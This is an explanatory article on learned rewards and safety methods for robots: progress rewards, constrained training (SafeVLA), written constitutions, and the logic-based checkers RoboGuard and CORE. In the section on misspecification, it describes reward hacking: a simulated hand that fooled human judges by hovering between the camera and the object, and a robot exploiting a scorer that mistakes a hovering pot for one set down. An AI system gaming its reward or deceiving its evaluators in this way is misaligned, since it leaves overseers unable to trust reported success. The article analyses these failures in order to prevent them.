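Physical Intelligence's own method, RECAP, which it used for its π\*0.6 model in late 2025, trains a *value function* similar to the progress score. The value function estimates how far the robot still is from completing the task, and the policy learns to favour actions that bring the robot closer than expected.

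Rewarding a robot for each gain in progress can teach it to stop before finishing a task, because reinforcement learning usually discounts later rewards. Suppose the discount is 10% per step. A robot that reaches 90% progress in its first step and then stays there gets a total reward of 0.9. A robot that reaches 50% in its first step and finishes in its fifth gets 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9⁴, or about 0.83, so the robot that never finishes gets more reward.

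Tan and colleagues avoid this with a known correction:

reward = reward for finishing + 0.9 × new progress − old progress

The robot that jumps to 90% now earns 0.81 for the jump but loses 0.09 for every further step it stays there. Over time, the discounted losses cancel the gain exactly. The progress terms add up to the same total whatever the robot does, so they guide learning without changing which behaviour is best. On three real tasks, the success rate was 85.0% with this correction and 41.3% without it. The correction doesn't help if the model mistakes an unfinished task for a finished one, because the system gives the reward for finishing when the model's progress estimate reaches 95%.

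Across eight real tasks, the full system averaged a 95.2% success rate after about 150 attempts per task, or roughly an hour of robot time. It needed one human demonstration of each task to adapt the reward model. A policy that imitated 50 demonstrations reached 9.8%, and reinforcement learning with only a success signal reached 68.0%.

### What 57.4% accuracy allows

Embodied reasoning models also judge progress while the robot is working. In Google's own tests, Gemini Robotics ER 2 correctly identified which fifth of a task the robot had reached 57.4% of the time. Guessing would be right 20% of the time if the video frames were spread evenly over the five fifths.

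On route B, the soup travels 5.6 m in 14 seconds, so each band covers 2.8 seconds and about 1.1 m. A correct answer only places the robot within that metre, and about two answers in five are wrong. The 57.4% accuracy also doesn't show whether the wrong answers miss by one band or by three. If the errors vary from frame to frame, this accuracy is probably good enough to notice over half a minute that the robot is stuck, or to sort good recordings from bad ones. It's not good enough to decide from a single frame that the pot is standing firmly on the table and the gripper can let go.

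That decision needs success detection, which Hansen and Xu test separately. ER 2 runs it on live video instead of still images to catch spills, slips and misaligned parts as they happen.

Slow scoring also limits these models. In *Large Reward Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained separate models for success, progress and comparison. The progress model took 360 milliseconds per score, while the comparison model took about 7 seconds because it wrote out its reasoning first. During training, they therefore requested a score every ten steps and reused it for the steps in between.

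### What better accuracy buys

Lee and colleagues found some evidence in simulation that more accurate reward models produce better policies. If this always held, developers could choose a reward model by its benchmark score and save weeks of robot time. The team took reward models at different stages of training, measured each one's error on recordings, and then used each model to train policies. Accuracy and the final success rate had a correlation of 0.83. Their real-robot results also support the link, but they cover only two models.

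An outside test by Wu and colleagues was less encouraging. They used several reward models to train a policy that started with a 55.6% success rate on simulated tasks. With RoboReward 8B, the success rate fell to 53.4%. It rose to 57.4% with Robometer, 58.9% with the team's own progress model and 60.7% with the simulator's true reward, so even a perfect reward model would have gained only about five points in this set-up. These differences are small, and each figure comes from a single training run. RoboReward was also at a disadvantage because it was built to score whole recordings but here had to supply a score every ten steps.

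Wu and colleagues got larger effects on real robots, where they used the scores to select training data. They recorded 60 attempts at each task, discarded the low-scoring ones, duplicated the best and trained the policy to imitate the resulting set. They did this once with scores from the ordinary Qwen3-VL and once with those from their own progress model, whose error on test recordings was 20% lower.

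| Task | Starting policy | Selected by Qwen3-VL | Selected by the trained progress model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy giraffe into bowl | 38.3% | 45.0% | 56.7% |
| Can onto cube | 43.3% | 31.7% | 55.0% |
| Open drawer | 46.7% | 18.3% | 61.7% |
| Tissue out of box | 8.3% | 95.0% | 88.3% |

The less accurate scorer made the policy worse on two tasks, but on the tissue task it led to slightly better results than the more accurate one. Higher accuracy therefore seems to make a bad outcome less likely without determining how good the policy will be. The kind of error probably matters more than the average error. A model that is often one level off may still rank attempts correctly, whereas one that is nearly always right but gives full marks for grabbing the wrong object will teach the robot to do that.

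An improvement in a policy doesn't prove that the reward tracks progress faithfully. Zhang and colleagues note that the result also depends on the policy, the learning algorithm and how people reset the scene.

### Completing the task and doing it safely

RoboReward's five levels describe only how closely the final state matches the instruction. A robot that delivers the soup to the table scores 5 whether it passed the child at 1 m or at 0.3 m. Training can even favour the closer pass if that route is faster. For example, if delivery earns 1 point and the algorithm discounts rewards by 1% per second, a 10-second route that passes the child at 0.3 m is worth 0.904, while a 14-second route that passes at 1 m is worth 0.869. The policy therefore learns to pass close to the child, even though the reward model scored both deliveries correctly.

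Progress scores reflect some kinds of harm, because many accidents also spoil the task. Liang and colleagues tested Robometer as a failure detector on 100 recordings. Seventy showed failures, and half of the failures were irreversible, such as drops and spills. Robometer's average F1 score, which combines how many failures a detector catches with how many of its alarms are right, was 0.81 out of 1. Spilling the soup would probably lower the progress score, but moving close to the child would not. The model also can't measure force, so it may miss a grip that is crushing something until the damage shows on camera.

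A progress score can also stay high after a spill or a drop, because successful recordings don't show the model where such an event belongs on the progress scale. *Dream2Reward* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) therefore scores each movement instead of each state. The model learns from successful demonstrations to predict how the scene should change next, and the reward depends on how closely the actual change matches that prediction in direction and size. An exact match scores 1, a change in the right direction but twice as large as predicted scores 0.35, and a change of the right size in the opposite direction scores −1. This penalizes departures from the demonstrations whether or not they are dangerous, so if the demonstrators carried soup close to children, the robot would get the full reward for doing the same.

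Researchers and developers mostly measure safety separately from task progress, if at all. Zhang and colleagues group the benchmarks in their survey by how faithfully a score tracks progress, how well it carries over to new conditions and how useful it is for training, but have no group for safety. Google tests ER 2's progress tracking on one set of benchmarks and its ability to follow safety instructions and detect nearby people on others. Liang and colleagues say they did not train Robometer to predict safety-critical states, and suggest adding a separate safety output. Training that output would require recordings labelled for danger, including some in which the robot did the job but came too close to someone.

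## When the learned reward is wrong, and limits kept outside it

A reward is *misspecified* when it ranks behaviours differently from how the people it is meant to serve would rank them. *Reward hacking* happens when a robot learns a behaviour that earns a high reward without doing what those people wanted. This can happen without any intent to cheat, because training strengthens any behaviour that scores well, including behaviour that scores well by mistake.

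In a well-known robot example from 2017, Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained a simulated hand to grasp an object, using human comparisons of video clips. The hand moved between the camera and the object, where it only looked as if it was holding something. OpenAI reported at the time that, to fix this, the researchers added thick white lines to the scene so that the human judges could estimate depth.

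Learned visual rewards have the same weakness. Liang and colleagues' robot arm, trained with RoboReward, learned to pick up the wrong object. Papers on robot rewards report the true success rate but seldom the learned reward the policy received at the same time, so there are few measurements of how far the two diverge.

### False positives and random noise

Suppose a reward model uses camera images to score a robot on putting a pot of soup on the table. From the camera's position, a pot held 2 cm above the table looks almost the same as one standing on it. The robot sets the pot down successfully in 60% of its attempts, but it can hold the pot just above the table every time. The table below compares each behaviour's average score under four reward models.

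| Reward model | Setting the pot down | Holding it above the table |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 0.60 | 0 |
| Reverses 20% of its verdicts at random | 0.56 | 0.20 |
| Misses 40% of real successes | 0.36 | 0 |
| Recognizes 95% of real successes but accepts 80% of hovering pots | 0.57 | 0.80 |

Random errors and missed successes both narrow the gap between the behaviours' scores, so training needs more attempts, but setting the pot down still scores higher. Hovering scores higher only under the last model. A policy trained on that model would be scored as succeeding in 80% of attempts when it never actually succeeds.

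A benchmark might not reveal the problem. If half of the test recordings show real successes, 5% show hovering and the rest show obvious failures, the last model is wrong on 6.5% of them, while the second and third are each wrong on 20%. The worst reward for training therefore looks like the most accurate of the three, because hovering is rare in the test recordings and becomes common only once training rewards it.

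Picking the action with the highest score can cause similar trouble even without training. *DenseReward* (Fang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) used reward models to steer a simulated arm directly. At each step, a program tried 28 small actions in the simulator and carried out the one the model scored highest. RoboReward 8B predicted progress more accurately than RoboReward 4B, with an average error of 0.230 against 0.275 on a scale from 0 to 1. But it guided the gripper less well, with an average closest approach to the target of 0.300 against 0.267 for the smaller model. The comparison covers only three objects, but a program that always takes the highest of 28 scores will tend to choose actions that the model overrates.

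### Repairing the reward model

One remedy is to show the model more failures. RoboReward created its failure examples from videos of successes, so they never show a cup actually slipping. Fang and colleagues instead made a simulated arm fail. They divided each task into reaching, grasping, lifting, moving and placing, and disturbed one stage at a time. Switching off collision avoidance caused crashes, shifting the grasp target made the gripper miss the object, and random rotations during transport made the object fall. In each case, the progress label rises until the accident and then declines. An automatic check discards episodes in which the disturbance didn't cause a failure, for example when the gripper caught the object despite the shifted target.

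DenseReward combined 12,481 simulated episodes with other recordings to make a dataset of about 27,000. Including failures in the training data reduced the model's average error from 0.131 to 0.081. On recordings of real robots, the full model's error was 0.259, about half that of the other models but three times its own error in the main simulator. The test recordings also came from the same sources as the training data, and their labels followed the same rules, which gave DenseReward an advantage over the other models.

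On a real arm, Fang and colleagues added the DenseReward score to an existing learning method. Success at stacking cups rose from 60% to 80%, and success at putting a ball in a basket rose from 40% to 70%. Each figure comes from ten trials, so the gains are two and three extra successes. These gains also reflect the whole scoring system, not just the synthetic failures. The synthetic failures are all accidents, and a policy in training may find a different kind of failure, like the hovering pot. Developers would have to collect those cases from the policy and retrain the reward model on them.

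Developers can also limit the damage from a wrong score through how they use it. In the real-arm experiments, the robot received −1 plus the model's score at every step until it completed the task, so a robot that stopped just short of the goal would keep losing points. Tan and colleagues' correction has the same effect. This works only if something other than the learned model determines when the task is complete.

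Developers can also train several reward models and subtract their disagreement from the average score. If five models give the hovering pot 0.9, 0.8, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2, the average is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.29, which leaves 0.31. Setting the pot down scores 0.57, so it ranks higher again if the models agree about it. But five models that learned from the same camera angle may all make the same mistake. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that ensembles reduced reward hacking in language models but did not eliminate it, because their members shared errors.

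Human spot checks are a quick way to catch a widespread exploit. If one in ten runs scored as successes is actually a failure, a person who reviews 20 of them at random has an 88% chance of seeing at least one failure. If the rate is one in a hundred, the chance is only 18%. The reviewer also needs to see more than the reward model did, for instance from a second camera, because the simulated hand in 2017 fooled human judges.

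### Treating the reward as evidence

These repairs help when the score fails to match what the designers meant. They don't help when the designers forgot something. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) addressed this in *Inverse Reward Design*. Designers write a reward with particular surroundings in mind, so the robot should treat it as evidence about what they want in those surroundings, and stay uncertain about anything that did not occur there. They assumed that designers are more likely to write a reward that leads to good behaviour in the place where they test it:

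P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true reward earned in the test environment by following the written one)

As in the Boltzmann model of human choices, β measures how reliable the designers are. The robot then uses Bayes' rule to infer the probable true rewards from the written one.

In the soup example, the developers wrote a reward of 10 points for delivery and −1 per metre walked. Suppose they tested this in a kitchen without children, and the robot starts by considering two possible true rewards equally likely. One is identical to the written reward, and the other also takes off 5 points for carrying hot soup near a child. Both give the same total in the test kitchen, so the written reward gives the robot no reason to favour either, and it still considers them equally likely.

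Now the robot enters a home with a toddler. The direct route is worth 6 points under the first reward and 1 under the second, and the detour is worth 3 under both. The direct route still has the higher average, 3.5, so uncertainty alone doesn't protect the child. The robot also has to avoid risk, for example by choosing the route with the best worst case, which is the detour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues combined their method with such cautious planning, and in a simulated grid world it enabled an agent to avoid lava that was missing from the designer's test map. But such a robot may avoid a new rug just as readily. To protect the child, it also has to represent children as something that might matter.

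### A limit on expected cost

Developers who remember the child still have to decide how much a close pass should count. If they include it in the reward as a penalty, its effect depends on the rest of the reward. Suppose the robot has limited time, so it delivers the soup on 95% of trips by the direct route and 80% by the detour. The direct route passes close to the child, which loses 5 points. With 10 points for delivery, the direct route averages 4.5 and the detour 8. If the developers raise the delivery reward to 100 because the robot seems sluggish, the direct route averages 90 and the detour 80. The direct route scores higher whenever delivery is worth more than about 33 points.

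The alternative is to keep harm out of the reward and count it as a separate *safety cost* with its own limit, d:

maximize expected reward, subject to expected cost ≤ d

Researchers call this a *constrained Markov decision process*. The usual way to solve it is with a *Lagrange multiplier*, λ, which acts as an adjustable price for harm. Training alternates between two steps. The policy learns to maximize reward − λ × cost, and then the program updates the price:

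new λ = old λ + step size × (average cost − d)

The price rises when the robot exceeds the limit and falls, though never below zero, when the robot stays under it.

Suppose each close pass counts as 1 against a limit of 0.1 per trip, and the step size is 2. Delivery earns 100 points, which gives the direct route a 15-point advantage over the detour. λ starts at 0, so the robot takes the direct route and λ rises by 1.8 per round, reaching 16.2 after nine rounds. The robot then switches to the detour, and λ falls by 0.2 per round until it drops below 15 and the robot takes the direct route again. After that, it takes the direct route in about one round out of ten. If delivery earned only 10 points, λ would hover around 1.5 and the robot would still take the direct route about that often, so changing the task reward no longer weakens the limit.

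But the robot still passes close to the child on one trip in ten. The constraint allows this because it limits only the average number of close passes per trip. That average is the same whether ten trips have one close pass each or one of them has all ten. Setting d to zero would forbid close passes altogether, but then λ could never fall. If training never eliminated close passes, λ would keep rising until training gave far more weight to avoiding risk than to delivering soup.

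### SafeVLA

In *SafeVLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied this method to a vision-language-action model. They started with SPOC, a model that had learned from demonstrations in simulated homes, and built a test environment called Safety-CHORES from 150,000 generated indoor scenes. The robot had to find an object, pick up an object in front of it, or do both in sequence.

The simulator adds a cost of 1 for each violation of five kinds:

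- getting stuck or colliding in a tight corner;
- hitting something the robot saw earlier but can no longer see;
- damaging or displacing fragile items near the target;
- knocking down something precariously placed, such as a knife on the edge of a table;
- touching dangerous equipment, such as a hot stove.

Zhang and colleagues set the limit at 20% of the cost that a policy trained only for task success reached. For finding objects, this allowed about 2.3 violations per run. Training took 15 million steps for each of the shorter tasks and 25 million for the combined one. The cost usually fell below the limit within the first million steps, and the policy then improved at the task more gradually. The table gives the success rate and the average cost per run.

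| Policy | Find | Pick up | Find and pick up |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPOC, before further training | 43.0%, cost 13.5 | 86.0%, cost 10.3 | 14.0%, cost 14.0 |
| Trained for task success only (FLaRe) | 82.2%, cost 12.4 | 91.2%, cost 7.1 | 60.5%, cost 43.4 |
| FLaRe with costs subtracted from the reward | 75.0%, cost 4.8 | 91.8%, cost 7.5 | 45.0%, cost 18.2 |
| SafeVLA | 86.5%, cost 1.9 | 92.8%, cost 0.4 | 63.7%, cost 8.1 |

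SafeVLA had the lowest cost and the highest success rate of these policies on every task. The paper reports an 83.58% reduction in cost compared with FLaRe, which matches the fall in total cost over the three tasks. The combined task accounts for most of that total, but the paper lists SafeVLA's cost on it as 8.084 in one table and 8.984 in another. Zhang and colleagues also compared the adjustable multiplier with several fixed penalties. None of the penalties that met the cost limit achieved as high a success rate.

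The policy also stayed fairly safe when it could not succeed. On a set of practically impossible tasks, SafeVLA averaged a cost of 2.20, while FLaRe averaged 71.68, much of it from repeated collisions. The hazards in the training scenes were important for this safety. When the policy was trained in simple one-room scenes without them, its cost for finding objects rose from 1.85 to 5.01, and its success rate fell to 64.5%.

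Most of the improvement comes from fewer collisions. In a breakdown by hazard, corners and blind spots account for 97% of the reduction compared with FLaRe. Violations for touching dangerous equipment rose from 0.020 to 0.065 per run. Every violation counts as 1, so bumping into a door frame counts as much as touching a hot stove. Zhang and colleagues chose this for simplicity and say that real deployments would need to weight violations by severity.

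SafeVLA also exceeded the limit when colours, lighting, materials or all three changed. Its average cost for finding objects rose to between 2.5 and 3.2, above the 2.3 allowed in training but still far below FLaRe's cost in unchanged scenes. Another test used five new safety rules that GPT-4 helped identify, such as not hitting walls. SafeVLA's cost under these rules was 0.53, compared with 11.14 for FLaRe. However, the original rules already covered more than 95% of the violations of each new rule, so the test shows little about unfamiliar hazards.

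There is little evidence from real hardware. Zhang and colleagues ran the pick-up task on a two-armed robot and published videos in which it avoids obstacles, but they give no success rate or violation count. The robot also relied on separate software to convert the camera images into the positions and orientations of objects.

### Replication and criticism

In *A Safe Action Is Not Enough*, Nguyen, Zimmer and colleagues (2026), a group led by a team at Huawei, reran the published SafeVLA models in simulation. Compared with versions trained only for the task, the safety-trained versions had 86% lower safety cost for finding objects, 76% lower for picking them up and 77% lower for doing both, and they succeeded more often on all three tasks. The main result therefore holds up outside the original laboratory, though on the same benchmark.

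Nguyen and colleagues also counted the runs without any violation, a number that an average cost doesn't show. On the combined task, the safety-trained model succeeded in 100 of 172 runs, but only 53 of those successes were free of the violations that the cost was meant to prevent.

A robot can also reduce its cost by completing fewer tasks. When Nguyen and colleagues re-ranked the model's 12 most likely actions at every step to favour those with less immediate risk, the cost of the combined task fell by half, from 3.47 to 1.74, but success fell from 57.0% to 36.6%. An action can be safe in itself but leave the policy with no safe way to finish. Their own method intervenes mainly when the policy repeats a move that failed or led to a collision, and it also considers recent failures. It reduced the cost by only 13%, but success fell only to 55.8%.

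Other critics object to the method itself. *VLSA* (2025) points out that this kind of training leaves nothing to enforce a boundary while the robot is running, and proposes a layer that checks commands as they are issued. *SafeDojo* (2026) objects that many constrained methods need a lot of trial and error, some of it unsafe. It trains the policy inside a model that predicts future video and the safety costs of each action, so the robot can make its mistakes in predicted scenes.

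*ShieldVLA* (2026) argues that limiting expected cost tends to leave some violations in place or make the robot too cautious. Its policy learns to estimate whether the robot can still avoid an unsafe state. Training maximizes the task reward in states where it can, and concentrates on getting back to safety near the edge of that region. The paper reports an average cost 57% lower than SafeVLA's across five benchmarks, and a success rate 13 percentage points higher.

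SafeVLA's safety costs come from a simulator that registers every object the robot touches. No such record exists in a real kitchen, so *ShieldVLA* has a vision-language model score safety from images according to a written rubric. This brings back the problem that a learned judge can be wrong. If the judge detects only 70% of close passes and training keeps the detected ones at 0.1 per trip, the true rate is about 0.14. If it consistently misses passes in which the counter hides the child from the camera, those passes are not counted, and training may push the robot towards routes where this happens.

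## How written principles are given to a robot

A safety cost counts only the kinds of harm that its designers listed. A sentence such as "keep hot liquids away from small children" covers tea and melted wax without anyone having to list them, provided a model can work out what the sentence requires in a particular kitchen. Designers can put a constitution of such sentences in a planner's prompt, check plans against it, or train a model on it. These methods differ in who can change the rules, how much delay they add, and what happens when two rules conflict.

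### Constitutional AI

The name comes from *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), a method developed at the AI company Anthropic to train a harmless chatbot without asking people to label harmful answers. The team started with a model trained only to be helpful and gave it about 183,000 prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. After each answer, the model received one of 16 written principles, drawn at random, and had to criticize its answer using that principle and then rewrite it. In the paper's example, a user wants to get into a neighbour's wifi. The model first recommends an app, then notes that this would invade the neighbour's privacy, and finally advises against it. The team ran four rounds of criticism and revision per prompt and trained a language model to imitate the revised answers.

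That model then generated two answers to each harmful prompt. Another model compared them under a principle, again drawn at random from a list of 16. The probabilities it assigned to the answers became the labels for training a preference model, a reward model for text. Reinforcement learning with this reward model produced the final assistant. People still supplied 135,296 comparisons, but only about which answers were helpful.

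The model's judgements replace human votes like those on the two soup routes. The principles are not ranked, so when they conflict, training averages the judgements without anyone deciding which principle should take priority. Suppose that, for many similar pairs, the model's label is 90% for the first answer under one principle and 80% for the second answer under another. The first answer's average label is then 55%, and the preference model scores it only about 0.2 points higher than the second.

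Crowdworkers judged the resulting assistant more harmless than one trained on human labels. But the preference model is still a learned reward, which the assistant can exploit. When Bai and colleagues trained the assistant for too long, it became overly harsh or added stock phrases telling users they were valued.

Anyone can read the 16 principles, but only the developer can change their effect, because that requires retraining the model. However, the trained model doesn't need to process the principles before it answers, so they add no delay.

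### Rules in the planner's prompt

For most robot constitutions, developers put a list of rules in the prompt of a model that plans or checks the robot's actions. The model reads the list every time, and its training stays the same.

Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues (2024), in *AutoRT*, used such a list when they let a fleet of robots at Google DeepMind choose their own tasks, in order to collect training data. Their constitution had several kinds of rules:

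- foundational rules, adapted from Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics;
- safety rules, which discouraged tasks involving people, animals, sharp or fragile objects, or electrical equipment;
- embodiment rules, which described the robot's limits, such as its maximum load and its single arm;
- a guidance rule, with a space for an optional human command.

When a robot reached a promising spot, a vision-language model described the scene and named five objects in it. A language model used this description and the constitution to propose a list of tasks. A language model then filtered the list, using a second prompt that also contained the constitution. For each task, it had to choose one of the available ways of controlling the robot or give a reason for rejecting the task. The system picked at random from the tasks that passed.

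If the robot stopped at a counter with a sponge, a knife and a full pot of soup, the planner might propose wiping the counter, handing someone the knife and lifting the pot with both hands. The filter should accept the wiping, reject the knife under a safety rule and reject the pot because the robot has only one arm.

Over seven months, 53 robots carried out about 77,000 trials in four office buildings, with each person supervising three to five mobile robots. A scripted picking program ran 73,293 of the trials and succeeded in 21%. People controlled the robots remotely in 3,060 trials and succeeded in 82%. RT-2, an early vision-language-action model, ran 936 trials and succeeded in 4.7%. These rates measure task completion, not safe behavior.

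Ahn and colleagues tested the rules separately. In 64 ordinary scenes, the planner proposed 259 tasks, of which people judged 31 unsafe or impossible. The filter caught 17 of the 31 but also rejected 28 acceptable tasks, so the share of acceptable tasks rose only from 88% to 93%. The 14 it missed were all meant for remote control, and the human operators refused to do them.

The rules made a bigger difference in five scenes that the researchers deliberately filled with hazards, including lifelike toy animals, sharp objects and people. The planner proposed 50 tasks with the rules in its prompt and 50 without them, and the researchers filtered each set both ways.

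| Where the rules were | Tasks accepted | Safe and feasible |
|---|---|---|
| In neither prompt | 34 | 5 (15%) |
| In the filter's prompt only | 14 | 8 (57%) |
| In the planner's prompt only | 39 | 26 (67%) |
| In both prompts | 30 | 25 (83%) |

A filter can only remove tasks, so it left only eight usable ones when the planner had no rules. When the prompts for both the planner and the filter included the rules, one in six accepted tasks was still unsuitable, and the filter had rejected ten good ones.

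An operator can change these rules by editing the text, and the change takes effect with the next task. The delay comes before the robot moves, while the models describe the scene, propose tasks and filter them. The rules can stop the robot from choosing a bad task, but they have no influence once it starts moving, even if a child walks up during the task. Ahn and colleagues therefore added conventional robot controls as a further layer.

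When two instructions in the prompt conflict, the outcome depends on how the language model interprets them. For example, a person may tell the robot to tidy away the knives while a safety rule discourages handling sharp objects. Both sentences are in the prompt, and nothing outside the model enforces a priority between them. A sentence ranking the instructions could help, but the model could misinterpret or fail to follow that sentence too. Ahn and colleagues acknowledge that a prompt doesn't guarantee obedience, and conclude that some human supervision remains necessary.

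### Rules generated from altered photographs

Rules written by hand cover only the hazards their authors thought of. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, had models generate rules from pictures of dangerous situations. It would be risky to stage such situations with real robots, so they altered ordinary pictures:

1. The program takes a frame from a video recorded in a home or office.
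2. A vision-language model suggests a change that would add a hazard, such as a small child next to the robot.
3. An image generator makes the change.
4. The vision-language model invents several contexts for the new picture. For each, it writes instructions that would have good, bad or neutral results, and rules that would prevent the bad ones.

In one case, the change put a chainsaw on a table. A demolition robot might be right to use it to cut off a table leg, but a robot butler clearing the table would be wrong to do so. One of the resulting rules is "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being".

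This process produces thousands of rules, and many overlap. The merging method that worked best goes through the rules one at a time. It adds a rule to the constitution only if the constitution doesn't already cover it and the rule creates no ethical conflict.

Next, a language model generates a situation in which a rule leads to a bad result, amends the rule to deal with it, and repeats the process. Sermanet and colleagues demonstrate this on Asimov's First Law, which forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. Their counterexample is a patient who will die without surgery. An incision is an injury, so a robot that takes the first half of the law literally refuses to operate, which breaks the second half. The amendment adds an exception that requires the robot to minimize harm instead of avoiding every injury.

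If the patient has a 90% chance of dying without the operation and a 5% chance with it, the amended law favours operating. But the robot now has to estimate both risks, which the original ban on injury did not require. If the patient refuses the operation, the law needs a further exception for consent. The soup rule also needs exceptions. If a child is reaching for a pot on the stove, the robot should probably move the pot, even though this means handling hot liquid near a child.

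Amendments make a constitution much longer. One set of 128 rules grew from 12,520 characters to 297,982 after ten rounds. At roughly four characters per token, a model would have to process about 75,000 tokens of rules for a check, and Sermanet and colleagues warn of the delay. Amending raised the benchmark scores of several generated constitutions but lowered the score of the Three Laws.

Sermanet and colleagues want people to review and edit every constitution before a robot uses it. A factory might add a rule that robots freeze when people are around, which wouldn't work for a hospital robot that has to be close to people. Users could realistically review a few pages of rules, but few seem likely to check 300,000 characters. The length also makes conflicts between rules harder to find. The merging step screens for conflicts, but later amendments can introduce new ones, and Sermanet and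 colleagues leave detecting those to future work.

### A separate checker

A planner with the rules in its own prompt must work on the task and check its own compliance at the same time. Sermanet and colleagues propose a "safety brain", a physically separate module between the planner and the robot's body. It would keep its own copy of the constitution and check each instruction against it. Users and remote operators could instruct the planner but would have no access to the module, so they couldn't change its rules. The module would also need trustworthy camera images.

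They did not build this module, but they tested its central question by putting it to a model in a separate query. In a live demonstration over video calls, the model allowed a person to use a knife on a banana but rejected this when a hand was on the board instead, citing rule 29, which forbids harming living things. In another call, it rejected cutting the banana, classifying it as a fragile item under rule 35. Because the model cites the rule it applied, a reviewer can find and rewrite the sentence that caused the false alarm. But the rule against damaging fragile items is reasonable, and an exception for bananas would not cover other fruit.

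The checker adds a model query to every instruction, which meant a wait of about 20 seconds in Zhu and colleagues' experiments. A smaller model might answer sooner but would also be more likely to misjudge a rule.

### Rules translated into logic

Checking can be more predictable if a language model only interprets the rules and an ordinary program compares the plan with them. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes RoboGuard, a system that works this way.

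A designer first writes a few general rules, such as avoiding hazardous areas, and describes what the robot can do. While the robot works, it builds a map of regions, the objects in them and the paths between them. A language model reads the rules and the map, reasons step by step, and translates each rule into *linear temporal logic*, a notation for statements about the order of events. This model never receives the user's request, so the request cannot influence how it interprets the rules.

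Suppose the same method is protecting the child in the kitchen, and the map shows the child on a play mat. The soup rule could become:

G(pick_up(soup) → X(!goto(play_mat) U put_down(soup)))

G means "always", the arrow means "implies", X means "from the next step", the exclamation mark means "not" and U means "until". The formula therefore means that whenever the robot picks up the soup, it must not go to the play mat until it has put the soup down. A plan to go to the stove, pick up the soup, cross the play mat and put the soup on the table breaks the formula at the third step. A plan that goes through the hall instead satisfies it.

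The program converts the formulas into a state machine and runs the proposed plan through it one action at a time. If the plan ends in an accepted state, the robot carries it out unchanged. Otherwise, RoboGuard replaces it with one that satisfies the rules. The replacement might not complete the delivery, because the formula only requires the robot to stay off the mat while carrying the soup.

In simulation, RoboGuard reduced the share of unsafe plans carried out from 92% to below 3% and allowed all the safe tasks. On a real wheeled robot, it stopped every unsafe plan and allowed all ten safe tasks. The unsafe plans came from deliberately harmful requests, and the safe tasks were simple, such as counting chairs. The results are so far better evidence that RoboGuard can stop misuse than that it avoids false alarms in an ordinary home.

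Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the final plan always satisfies the formulas, but not that the formulas express what the designer meant. The failures all came from missing or inappropriate formulas, and they became about three times as common when the language model had to write formulas without reasoning first. The map can also be wrong. If the child is missing from it, nothing prompts the model to write a formula about the play mat.

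Designers can change the rules in ordinary language without retraining. For a simulated rescue robot, the team dropped the rule about privacy and added one against obstructing first responders. For a construction robot, they removed the ban on hazardous areas. Each check takes one model query and about 4,330 tokens. The checking program goes through the actions in the plan without further queries.

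RoboGuard joins all the formulas with "and", so no rule can override another. Suppose one rule requires the robot to go to anyone who is hurt and another forbids it to enter hazardous areas. If someone is hurt in a hazardous garage, the formulas become F(goto(garage)), meaning "eventually go to the garage", and G(!goto(garage)), meaning "never go to the garage". No plan satisfies both, so the guarantee of a safe plan can't apply. A program can detect this contradiction before the robot moves, but someone still has to decide whether the robot should go in. A language model with both rules in its prompt may follow one of them without reporting a conflict.

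### Rules inferred from the camera image

RoboGuard needs a designer's list of rules. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) introduces CORE, a later system that works without one. CORE receives only broad guidelines, such as following the social norms for pedestrians, and a vision-language model infers specific rules from what the camera shows.

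CORE's model writes each rule as a type of object combined with one of four spatial terms (on, near, around or between), rather than in temporal logic. If there is a wet-floor sign ahead, for example, the model might mark the floor as safe and the area around the sign as unsafe. It can also mark the space between traffic cones in a line as unsafe, even though the robot would fit through. A separate filter then adjusts the robot's movement to keep it out of the unsafe areas.

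In simulation, CORE prevented 93.3% of unsafe movements, compared with 16.6% for rules that a language model had written before the robot entered the building. Those rules covered obvious hazards such as warning signs but missed hazards that depended on the particular place. On a real four-legged robot, CORE correctly handled 86.6% of the safe tasks and the same share of the unsafe ones, with 15 trials of each.

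CORE took an average of 4.1 seconds to infer rules from an image, while the robot received a new movement command every 0.1 seconds. The robot therefore receives about 41 commands before a new hazard can lead to a new rule, and at 0.5 metres a second it travels about 2 metres in that time. Some failures in simulation happened because the model identified the hazard too late. A smaller model needed only 2.2 seconds but produced correct rules for 75% of test images instead of 88%. Leaving out the step-by-step reasoning saved 1.3 seconds but lowered accuracy on safe areas from 91% to 61%, which would make the robot avoid many places it could safely go.

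CORE resolves conflicts by subtracting every unsafe area from the safe ones, so prohibitions always override permissions. For example, if a robot carrying soup can only reach the table by going past a child, it stops and keeps holding the soup.

People can read CORE's rules and the model's reasons for them, but each rule takes effect as soon as the model writes it. A designer can therefore review the guidelines and the four spatial terms beforehand, but not the rule the robot will follow when it meets the child.

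### Training a model to use its constraints

Rules in a prompt have no effect if the model overlooks them. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) further trained Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, an embodied reasoning model, to check such rules properly, using 200 images paired with physical constraints. The model has to point to the objects in the image that the robot may handle under the constraint. One constraint in their benchmark limits each arm to 10 kg, requires two arms for objects of 10 to 20 kg and forbids lifting anything heavier.

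For each training pair, the researchers provided the answer and the reasoning that should lead to it. The model lists every object in the image, marks whether each one satisfies the constraint, and then points to those that do. After the model had learned to imitate these examples, the researchers added reinforcement learning with a penalty whenever it pointed to a forbidden object, even if all its other points were correct. The model could have avoided this penalty by pointing to as little as possible, but its general pointing accuracy did not change significantly.

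The trained model violated fewer constraints than any of the leading models it was compared with. Its reasoning also became 50% shorter on average, which probably reduced the delay.

The fixed format makes mistakes easier to find. In one example, the robot must not touch anything hot from friction, and the picture shows a smoking rope. Before training, the model pointed at the hot part. After training, it listed the objects and chose cooler ones, but it seems to have listed the rope coiled on the ground twice, as both forbidden and allowed.

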